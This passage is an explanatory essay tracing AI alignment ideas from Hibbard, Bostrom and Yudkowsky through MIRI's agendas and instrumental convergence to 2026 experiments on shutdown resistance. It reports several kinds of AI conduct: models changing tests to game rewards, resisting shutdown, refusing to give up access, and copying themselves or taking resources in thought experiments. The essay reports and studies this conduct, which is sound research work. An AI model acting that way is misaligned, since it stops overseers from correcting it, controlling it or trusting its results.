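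Today's language models easily recognise that a microscopic smiley is not a happy person, which supports Hibbard's expectation that capable learners would pick up ordinary human concepts. But models trained by reinforcement still sometimes exploit their scoring, for example by changing the tests that check their code, and some can answer, when asked, that the user would not want this. So better understanding has not removed the gap between the reward and its purpose, which was Yudkowsky's main concern, although that gap has led to nothing like his galaxy of smileys.

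Hibbard later moved away from reward signals. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) he proposed that an agent score outcomes by its learned model of the world instead of by what it observes, so that it would gain nothing by deceiving its own senses. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows formally that if an agent can alter its own reward signal and wants only a high reward, it does best by fixing the signal at its maximum. The same paper explains that scoring states of the world does not always prevent this, because some such scores also favour self-delusion. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also explains that any score based on the agent's model only approximates what the designers intended, because the agent learns that model from a limited history with limited computing power.

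### Bostrom's final goal

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) recommends giving a superintelligence philanthropy as its top goal. He argues that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. The designers wouldn't have to define the goal in detail, because they could ask the superintelligence to estimate what people would want if they had more time, memory and intelligence to think about it.

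Bostrom argues that the goal would last because an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. Yudkowsky's AI with three fixed supergoals would refuse to lose one for the same reason. Similarly, a friend would not want to become someone who would hurt you.

Bostrom limits the argument to agents with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identifiable top goal. People have competing drives and may have no top goal at all, so the argument need not apply to them. He takes this as a reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure. Developers don't write such a structure into trained networks, so the argument doesn't apply to those systems without further evidence about their goals. It also covers only deliberate changes, and an AI trying to preserve its goal could still damage it by mistake while rewriting itself.

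A bad goal would last as well as a good one. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the earth into factories and resists any attempt to change that goal. Yudkowsky had treated this kind of resistance as a fault, so he wanted an AI to doubt its stated goals. Bostrom would let designers leave the details to the superintelligence. This helps if they have chosen the right goal and described it vaguely, but if they have chosen the wrong one, the AI's commitment to it makes things worse.

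He nevertheless wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, provided that its makers took great care. If advanced nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive its military uses and then the arrival of superintelligence. A friendly superintelligence that came first could help with the dangers of nanotechnology.

### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that anyone could guarantee good behaviour. A proof would require new mathematics, a formal definition of Friendliness and perhaps a formal description of the physical world. They looked instead for measures that would make a good outcome more likely in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is not confined to narrow tasks:

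1. Build in several kinds of ethical ability, including reasoning, habit and sensitivity to other people's feelings.
2. Teach ethics through example and practice, at a level that suits the system's stage of development.
3. Give the system stable top goals and let it derive subgoals from them.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.
5. Connect the system to the "Global Brain", their name for humanity together with its computers and networks.
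6. Help people who disagree deeply to find values they can share.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support and correct one another.
8. Develop the software and the theory of machine ethics together.
9. Start developing advanced AGI early.

The third proposal is looser than Bostrom's because only a significant part of the system's activity has to follow from its top goals. A web of related concepts would give each goal its meaning and make it harder to remove. Goertzel and Pitt were trying out such a system in OpenCog, their open-source AGI project, where characters in a virtual world sought energy, certainty and company. They had not yet chosen any of these goals to promote Friendliness.

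Goertzel and Pitt looked for shared values through a method that had helped to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. People with opposed views explored possible futures together in detail and reached a new position that kept something essential from each side. Goertzel and Pitt wanted internet tools that could do this globally and supply an AGI's top goals. Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, extended the idea by proposing to teach AGIs ethics as negotiation. An AGI would ask people how they want it to treat them, rather than only applying a universal principle. Cox conceded that a strong party can negotiate in bad faith, as the Athenians did when they demanded the surrender of the island of Melos.

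A community of AGIs could restrain a member that began behaving badly, but Goertzel and Pitt admit that this would fail if the member suddenly became much more powerful than the rest. Natural selection could also act on such a community, as it could on the diverse populations of AIs that Yudkowsky had opposed.

The case for starting work on AGI early is that the same ideas produce slower progress on weaker computers, which leaves more time for ethical theory to keep up. This helps only if researchers use the time to work on ethical theory. Starting early may also bring powerful AGI sooner, which would cancel some of the extra time.

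Goertzel and Pitt favoured open development, which lets outsiders find flaws and doesn't require anyone to trust a self-appointed elite, though they accepted that malicious groups could copy the work. Unlike Hibbard, they expected little from governments. Countries would compete for the benefits of AGI, and nobody could say how intelligent a chatbot or a cleaning robot would have to be before it became illegal. That is a stronger argument against a ban than against Hibbard's plan, which would permit intelligent machines but restrict their motives, although inspectors would still need a way to determine those motives.

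### Where the values come from and what preserves them

| Proposal | Source of the values | Who chooses them | What preserves them through self-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Moral codes that helped societies to prosper | Designers at first, then societies of AIs | The values remain useful to AIs that deal with one another |
| Hibbard | Human happiness | Individuals by what makes them happy, and voters through laws on motives | Continued learning from people, and regulation of design |
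| Bostrom | A philanthropic top goal | The designers, with details left to the superintelligence | The AI's present goal gives it no reason to adopt another |
| Goertzel and Pitt | Ethical teaching and values that people have worked out together | Teachers and the wider public | Stable top goals, slow change, and supervision by people and other AGIs |

Hibbard's laws would bind the people who build machines, so they would protect later generations only if each machine also obeyed them when designing its successor. Hall and Bostrom instead give the AI its own reason to keep its values. Hall's AIs stay honest because they need one another, and an AI that became far more capable than the others would lose that reason. Bostrom's AI could remain philanthropic even if it had no equals. If it had many competitors, however, keeping its philanthropic goal would not stop less generous AIs from acquiring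 more resources and leaving more successors, a danger Bostrom examined in a separate essay on the future of evolution.

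## From designs to lists of research problems, 2004 to 2015

Bostrom had suggested in 2003 that a superintelligence could estimate what people would want if they had more time and intelligence to think about it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to define that estimate precisely enough for an AI to make it. He warned that a good goal would be useless by itself. Programmers would also need a way to keep the goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself, and a kind of goal that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity by accident, as making people smile might. He thought keeping the goal fixed was fairly straightforward in theory, but ten years later his institute listed it among its unsolved problems.

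### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. For harder questions, the AI needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky called a dynamic, for working out what people would choose. He proposed starting with one that extrapolates the wishes of all humankind. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together", and would act where the resulting wishes agree.

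An extrapolated wish can contradict a present one. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

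He named three things that make a volition less reliable. Spread is unpredictability, muddle is self-contradiction, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Someone's volition is muddled if, for example, they would refuse a banana if you brought one and complain if you didn't. When people disagree, the strength and clarity of their preferences count as well as their numbers, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

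Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it. He had confused a starting procedure with a description of a pleasant future. The procedure only has to determine what people would want to replace it with. A rule that requires wide agreement for every change could keep the programmers' first attempt in place forever.

Some readers feared a tyranny of the extrapolated majority and asked why the AI shouldn't follow each person's volition separately. Yudkowsky answered that a collective procedure could later hand control to individuals, but separate individual procedures could never revise the rules for how they interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right on the first attempt. He also pointed out that the wish for a six-month-old to become a human adult exists in other people's minds, not in the baby's.

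Another worry is that the programmers still choose where to start. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were careful enough to fear their own mistakes. He would advise them to distrust their present views and extrapolate from everyone, so he thought he should do the same. This is a fair way to choose between rivals, but it doesn't remove the programmers' influence. He conceded that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different final definitions.

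Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no. The judge could stop a bad future, but could also stop a good one because it looked strange. Many Americans of 1800, for example, would have recoiled from the America of 2000, some of them because slavery had ended. Yudkowsky left open whether the plan needed a judge.

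The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the main problems that such a procedure would be hard to program and that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if people's wishes proved too chaotic. That would protect people from a bad guess, but it would leave them without a Friendly AI and would do nothing about anyone else's AI. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the idea as worth trying only if you are extremely confident that you can align an AI with complicated goals, so on that view it is of no use for a first attempt.

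### Asking other people to help

By 2010 the Singularity Institute was looking for outside researchers. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) said the institute was too small to do all the necessary work. They wanted computer scientists to study programs that modify themselves but keep their goals, and neuroscientists to investigate whether a computer could emulate the brain of a person with known motives. They also called for models of how AI might grow, better forecasting, and international cooperation, since the least careful competitor might win an arms race. They expected AIs that developed under evolutionary pressure to spend resources on reproduction rather than on supporting humans, and they asked evolutionary theorists how to prevent something similar among emulated brains.

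Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky and colleagues expected most AIs to want to keep their goals, but they thought keeping goals stable would be hard. An AI might make a million changes to its code, one after another, and it would have to avoid a catastrophic error in every one. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the goals would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all. Ordinary testing can't show that the risk per change is far below one in a million, so they looked for something closer to proof. They thought this was possible because a computer chip is almost perfectly predictable, and because the proof would concern only what the AI was trying to do. Inspecting Deep Blue, for example, might show that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones, even though it couldn't show that Deep Blue would beat Garry Kasparov.

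Perfect stability would also cause problems, because an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested giving the AI a fixed goal that refers to what people would say after further reflection, so that its conclusions could still change.

In *So You Want to Save the World*, Luke Muehlhauser (2011) of the Singularity Institute drew up a much longer list of nearly thirty questions, sorted into AI architectures, AI goals and strategy. The technical questions included how to confine a powerful AI and how an AI could safely revise its own way of making decisions. The philosophical ones included whose values to extrapolate, what counts as a human, and what to do while nobody knows which moral theory is right. The strategic questions covered arms races, fundraising and secrecy. Secrecy mattered because most of the work on architectures would help people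 build dangerous AI as well as Friendly AI. Muehlhauser warned that many of the questions were still imprecise, and that making them precise was part of the work.

One of his examples, the "5-and-10 problem", illustrates the warning, because a reader pointed out that he had linked to a description of a different problem. In the correct version, an agent must choose between $5 and $10 and knows that it always takes the larger amount. It reasons, "Suppose I take the $5. I always take the larger amount, so $5 must be more than $10. Therefore I should take the $5." The agent goes wrong because it supposes that it does something its own code rules out, and almost anything follows from a contradiction. A person wouldn't make this mistake, but an AI that reasons about its own code needs a general rule for imagining choices it won't make, and nobody had one.

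### Why values are hard to write down

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm argue that human values are too complex to specify easily. They imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles you give it, precisely and forever. If you ask for the most pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its best experience. If you ask for the least human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If you ask it to satisfy people's desires, it rewires everyone to want only to lie on the ground, because that is easier than satisfying desires that conflict.

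Rules do little better, because the machine could remove a rule outside its goals, as Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2001, and a rule inside its goals would need an exact definition of words like "harm". Muehlhauser and Helm also rejected teaching by example, and retold the story of the army's tank detector to explain why.

They then described an experiment in which researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand before asking for reasons. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. One man who had picked a solemn face said, "I like her smile". Brain research suggests that several systems compete to value things. One repeats whatever worked before, while another plans towards a goal. The value a person gives an object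 also depends on factors such as whether they believe they own it.

The photograph experiment shows that people are poor judges of their own reasons, but a value people are unaware of can still be simple. The brain research is better evidence that values are complex. The genie examples show that several simple goals leave out things most people care about, though a committed hedonist could accept the universe of tiny happy minds. The examples also assume a machine that is enormously powerful and completely literal. Today's language models are much less literal, but a model could understand what people want without pursuing it, a distinction that also came up in the dispute over Hibbard's plan.

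Muehlhauser and Helm recommended extrapolating people's values, partly because they hoped reflection would make those values simpler and more consistent. They conjectured that the brain's planning system might contain a consistent ranking of outcomes that habit and impulse usually obscure. If so, researchers could read the ranking from the brain instead of inferring it from erratic behaviour. They left open whose values to use, whether those values would converge and whether anyone could extrapolate them without doing harm.

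### The technical agenda of 2014

The institute changed its name to MIRI in 2013 and turned to mathematical research. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. They chose problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. For example, people could not safely trust an AI that had a motive to deceive them with the work of making itself correctable.

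Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory to come before practice, and they used chess as their example. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search it all, but programmers who know the ideal know what their shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to find a similar ideal for intelligence in general.

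#### Reliable agents

Even a simple goal is hard to specify in terms of an AI's model of the world. Suppose an AI's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and its programmers define diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. The AI's model is a program it has learned from experience, so there must be a way to identify which parts of that program represent carbon atoms. If the AI later replaces its atomic model with quantum physics, the new model may contain nothing that clearly matches the definition.

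Self-improvement raises a deeper problem, because an AI can't predict everything a more intelligent successor will do. If it could, the successor would not be more intelligent. The AI therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an AI that relies on such a system can't prove that its own reasoning is sound, or that a successor using the same system is trustworthy. It could trust a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation would have to reason from weaker assumptions than the last. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb. They reported partial solutions and noted that similar difficulties appear in some systems that reason with probabilities.

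They also wanted a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of what you already know. You might know every part of a complicated machine and still be unable to work out which of two chutes a ball will come out of, but standard probability theory assumes that you would know.

#### Tolerance of error

Because programmers will make mistakes, Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents that accept correction, a property they called corrigibility. Their test case was a shutdown button. If an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being off at 0, it will try to stop anyone from pressing the button. If the programmers raise the value of being off to 20, it will try to get the button pressed. Stuart Armstrong proposed making the agent value the two outcomes exactly equally, whatever its prospects, so that it would have no reason to cause or prevent a shutdown. Soares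 and Fallenstein considered this only a partial solution. One weakness is that an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working, or to put one in the machines it builds.

#### Value learning

For goals too complex to write down, the agent would have to learn from examples. Soares and Fallenstein feared that an agent trained on pictures of happy people might build simple animatronic figures that imitate happiness, a concern similar to Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard. They proposed that the agent look for questions its examples leave open, such as whether the figures have to be human, and ask about them. It would also need to judge which questions matter, so that it doesn't ask about irrelevant details such as whether there is a breeze in the picture.

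They too thought that understanding a purpose doesn't make anyone adopt it. People who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction don't conclude that contraception is wrong.

A reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the announcement on the discussion site LessWrong, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and wrote that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein had already argued that starting early was wiser than trying to find all the theory at the last minute. The reader was largely right about what the eventual machines would need, since developers reached powerful AI through large trained networks without first solving the problems on MIRI's list.

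### The broader survey of 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, wanted to guide researchers who might apply for its grants. Its *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015) drew on MIRI's agenda and Muehlhauser's list, but also covered unemployment, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It grouped the technical questions under four headings:

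- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity: making sure that a system that meets them doesn't still behave badly.
- Security: preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control: letting people correct a system that is already running.

A robot vacuum cleaner shows why verification is not enough. If its requirement is to clean up as much dirt as possible, it can keep emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. An engineer could prove that the robot meets this requirement perfectly. The requirement should have been to keep the floor clean, but no proof can show that a requirement captures what people want, because nobody has a formal definition of what people want. The institute used the same four headings for today's software and for superintelligence, presenting the long-term problems as harder versions of ones engineers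 already knew.

In the survey, the institute was more cautious than Bostrom or Yudkowsky about whether an AI would keep its goals. For example, an AI with the goal of getting as many souls as possible into heaven might conclude that there are no souls. It would then have to reinterpret or abandon that goal, and neither choice follows from wanting to preserve it. The institute therefore treated goal retention as a hypothesis, and proposed looking for evidence in how people's values change as they grow up and learn.

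### What became of the lists

MIRI soon adapted its questions to machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described eight research areas that concern two problems: how to choose the right objective for a learning system, and how to avoid harm when the objective doesn't quite match what its designer intended.

Developers have since worked on several of the older problems in new forms, though without achieving the guarantees that MIRI wanted. They train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a practical kind of value learning. They test whether models resist correction or shutdown. They also restrict what models can reach during tests and try to read what a network represents from its internal activity. The 2015 survey had called for research on containment and on reading an AI's beliefs and goals from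 outside.

Developers have mostly stopped working on the more mathematical problems. A trained network has no written definition of diamond to carry over into a new theory of physics. Developers train and test each new model instead of requiring its predecessor to prove that the new one is trustworthy. Whether good goals will pass from one generation of AI to the next, the question behind the Löbian obstacle, therefore depends on training and on which models people choose to keep and build on.

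MIRI has changed direction more than once. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because, as MIRI recalls, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Technical safety research later became its main work until about 2022, according to MIRI (2025), and it now does only a small amount of that research in-house. One reason for this change, according to a footnote that a reader quoted under MIRI's 2024 strategy update, is that Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability, and should enhance human intelligence first.

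Today MIRI mainly tries to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In 2025 it spent about $7.1 million and had one team for communications and another for governance. Yudkowsky and Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year. By June 2026 donations had roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Its newer research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, is a list of policy questions. MIRI would prefer to build the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, which it calls an "Off Switch", and later to halt frontier development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out draft terms that would stop dangerous advances but leave people free to use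 current, safe AI.

The new off switch is for governments to use on an industry, whereas the shutdown button of 2014 was for programmers to use on a single machine. MIRI has also published a policy memo on the older problem, warning that AI agents will probably soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control, so a company or government could no longer count on being able to shut them down.

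## Whether a designed mind would have evolved motives

Yudkowsky's plan in *Creating Friendly AI* depended on his claim that selfishness comes from natural selection. He thought it hopeless to keep a selfish mind enslaved, especially one that could rewrite itself, so his plan required a mind with no selfishness to suppress.

### The argument of 2001

His argument runs as follows:

1. Human motives centre on the self because natural selection acted mainly on individuals.
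2. Such motives are complex adaptations, with many parts that have to work together.
3. Complex adaptations don't appear in a program by themselves.
4. A designed AI will therefore lack self-centred motives unless someone adds them.

Yudkowsky used "selfishness" to mean any goal system centred on its owner, including kinds that nobody would call wicked. People have much the same goals, but each person wants food, safety and status for themselves. Natural selection explains this pattern, because a creature's genes spread through its own survival and offspring. Kindness to relatives and allies could spread too, since it helped the creature's genes or brought favours in return.

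Another explanation is that any mind able to think about itself will come to value itself. Yudkowsky answered that such a mind would value its goal system. Humans, however, value the whole person, which is what reproduces. This rules out one version of the explanation, but not the possibility that a mind might value whatever its picture of itself includes.

Yudkowsky explained self-serving beliefs in the same way. In his example, four equally able people want to be chief of a tribe. The first admits to wanting the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and claims to be no better than the others. The third wants to serve the tribe and sincerely but wrongly believes he would be far better than the others. The fourth wants the perks and lies about her motives and ability. The tribe has no reason to support the first, the second promises nothing special, and people are good at spotting liars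 like the fourth, so the third wins. Over many generations, selection favours people who sincerely overrate themselves. Yudkowsky thought an AI without that history would be as likely to slant its beliefs in favour of a random tadpole as in its own favour. He conceded that a malfunction would more often affect something inside the AI than a tadpole.

The third premise is the weakest today. Yudkowsky argued that complex adaptations don't appear spontaneously, just as pizzas don't start growing on palm trees. That is reasonable for code people write by hand, but training builds a lot of complex machinery that nobody wrote or asked for, as long as it improves the network's score. For a trained network, the premise would have to be that self-centred motives don't appear unless the training rewards them or the data contains them, and either could happen without anyone intending it.

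If the argument holds, an AI would lack self-interest from the start, unlike a person who has given it up. Yudkowsky imagined pointing at a young AI and saying, "Look at that!" The AI turns round to see what is behind it, not realizing that it is the one being pointed at. An older AI would understand a question about its own welfare but would have no motive to act on it.

### A punch in the nose

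Yudkowsky's main example is a punch in the nose. A person's adrenaline rises and their hands form fists before they think. A young AI might notice only that a fist has hit its nose, and decide to stand somewhere else next time. If it knew that people usually act for reasons, it might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself from time to time.

To invent the idea of hitting back, an AI would have to work out that the attacker meant to cause damage, that the target was the AI as a whole and not just the part that was hit, that two parties can be opponents in life as they are in chess, and that people are less likely to attack someone they expect to retaliate. None of this is obvious to a mind that doesn't already divide the world into itself and everyone else. If someone who hates a traffic-control AI removes one gigabyte of its memory, the AI can see that it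 will now predict congestion less well, but it has no special reason to conclude that anyone hates it. Even an AI that understood all this might decide against hitting back, because onlookers could demand the destruction of a machine that hit a human.

An AI could still calculate that retaliation would serve its goals, and Yudkowsky asked whether it would then give itself an instinct to retaliate. He thought humans have this instinct for two reasons. Evolution produced retaliation long before general intelligence, and evolution can't build up abstract knowledge in small steps. Human neurons also send only about 200 signals a second, so people have no time for a long chain of reasoning in a fight. A computer running at two billion steps a second can repeat the reasoning almost instantly. An instinct might make the AI respond 0.01% or perhaps 1% faster, but would also make it retaliate when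 that damaged its other goals. By its own standards, the AI should keep retaliation as a subgoal and reconsider it each time.

In the example, a person and an AI might both hit back, but the AI would stop as soon as hitting back no longer helped.

### Reasons that need no evolution

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the main reply in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, by which he meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include improving themselves, protecting themselves and their goals, and acquiring resources.

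Omohundro illustrated this with a chess-playing robot in a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). The robot did not evolve and has no fear of death. But if it cares only about chess and can predict the effects of its actions, it will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources, because both lead to more chess. Omohundro compared it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

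In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the general claim instrumental convergence. Some aims make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people file tax returns, for example, but nobody says they have a drive to do so. He also argued that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check the count, if it lost nothing by checking.

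Yudkowsky had already accepted much of this in 2001. He listed survival and the conversion of all available matter into computers among the "convergent subgoals" that many different supergoals would produce. He added that an AI with such subgoals would not itself need to survive, as long as the future contained a capable agent with the same goals, even a stranger from the star Aldebaran. Bostrom similarly thought that software able to copy itself might care little about any particular copy, but would still have a reason to preserve its goals.

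Yudkowsky and Omohundro agreed that an AI need not value survival for its own sake, but could still have reasons to survive. Yudkowsky didn't regard such convergent subgoals as a serious problem for a Friendly AI, because it would reject any way of protecting itself that hurt people. Omohundro started from goals such as playing chess, which don't include people's welfare and so give the AI no reason to spare them. They therefore disagreed mainly about how likely designers are to get the goal right. If designers get it wrong, an AI with no selfish motives could still behave selfishly by preserving itself at other people's expense.

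Omohundro also described an exception that weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion about the punch. In a conflict, an agent might benefit from adding revenge to its final values, even revenge that does it more harm than good, and letting its rivals see the change. Rivals could then no longer hope that the agent would reconsider and decide revenge wasn't worth the trouble. Yudkowsky had weighed the speed of an instinct against its inflexibility but left out its value as a threat, although elsewhere in the book he noted that people prefer allies whose loyalty doesn't depend on immediate advantage. Omohundro considered the case unusual, and it works only if rivals can verify the agent's values. If they can, a designed mind could adopt a motive very like an evolved instinct through calculation alone.

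### How strong the convergence is

Omohundro and Bostrom argued mostly in words. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model. They divided the universe into regions and gave an agent a score for the final state of each one. The agent tries to maximise the total:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the state of region i. If Uᵢ is the same for every state, the agent is indifferent to that region. Suppose humans live in such a region, and the agent can act there in a way that yields more resources than it uses. Taking the surplus can't lower the agent's score, and raises it if the best plan for some other region needs those resources. The agent will therefore take them unless its goals give it a specific reason not to. It will trade with others only while trade brings it more than force would.

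The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow was less convinced. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he distinguished between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first.

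Gallow then imagined a superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible ways of ranking outcomes, and asked which choices it would be more likely than chance to make. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and keeping more choices open for later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

The two results differ largely because they assume different agents. An agent whose desires are drawn at random from every possible ranking of outcomes is almost never indifferent to anything, so it is as likely to dislike the results of surviving as to like them. The agent that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe doesn't care what happens in some regions, and will use them for whatever it does care about. The goals people give machines are usually closer to the second kind, since an instruction to make paperclips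 doesn't mention most of the world. But real tasks also have deadlines and use up resources, which the model leaves out by assuming a free surplus. The two analyses suggest that an agent has strong reasons to preserve itself if it has a long, open-ended goal and can easily protect itself, and weak reasons if it has only a short task.

### Horns and intelligence

The evolutionary argument reached a wider public in 2019, when the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence doesn't create the desire to dominate "any more than horns do", and that people connect the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate one another. Orangutans, for example, are highly intelligent and mostly live alone, while female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear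 hierarchy. Zador and LeCun also argued that AI didn't need to develop a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ambition comes automatically with intelligence, but not to Omohundro, whose robot resists being switched off so that it can keep playing chess. The article set off a public argument about this point, and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio took part. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell had already co-written *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which shows that an agent certain of its goal stands to gain by disabling its off switch, unless the person in charge is perfectly rational. The result depends on the agent's certainty, and Yudkowsky had designed his AI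 to be uncertain about its goal.

### Motives learned from human writing

Language models have a third possible source of self-preservation, which is the human writing they learn to predict. The people who wrote it mostly wanted to stay alive, and some of them wrote stories about machines that fight back, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A model that has learned how such characters behave might act the same way when someone threatens to delete it, even if it did not evolve and has not worked out that survival would help with its task.

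The early writers came close to this idea. In a footnote about the punch, Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly stupid AI might find "punch back" in its memories of human literature, but he added that an AI so insensitive to context might equally well start strangling the person who hit it, or weep and complain that he no longer loved it. Bostrom thought that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit its owner's motives. Neither described a system that gets most of its abilities from predicting human writing. In such a system, a motive that took evolution millions of years to build could enter through the data, bypassing Yudkowsky's third premise.

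In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The experiment shows that a model can pick up conduct from descriptions of AI, but because the scores cover misaligned behaviour in general, it doesn't show how much of any model's self-preservation comes from those descriptions.

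### What language models do

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and arranged for a shutdown before they could finish. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

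One explanation is that the models were trying to finish the problems and had unclear instructions about which order took priority. Clearer instructions to allow the shutdown reduced resistance in most models but didn't end it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that staying on did no significant harm in this experiment, and that most of the other models' results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The experiment also can't distinguish a desire to survive from a desire to finish the maths, because a model had to stay on to finish.

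Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, tried to separate them. They wrote 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion, report its own fault or pass its work to a replacement. The agent had simulated tools, so the researchers could compare what it said with what it did. They defined self-preservation as behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. Other language models judged the conversations, and fixed rules determined whether the required step took place. The researchers had first checked the main judge against human ratings.

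Fifteen models from six developers showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In 70% of those cases the step never happened. Rates ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro, so self-preservation didn't simply rise with each new generation. Agents were most reluctant to give up access or computing power, and showed self-preservation in 69% of those episodes. This fits Omohundro's prediction about resources. However, the researchers had written the basic scenarios to put agents under pressure, and the rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

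Pairs of nearly identical scenarios are more informative about the cause:

| The agent's task | Self-preservation in one version | Self-preservation in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Take a knowledge test | 24% when a high score leads to its deletion | 5% when the score changes nothing |
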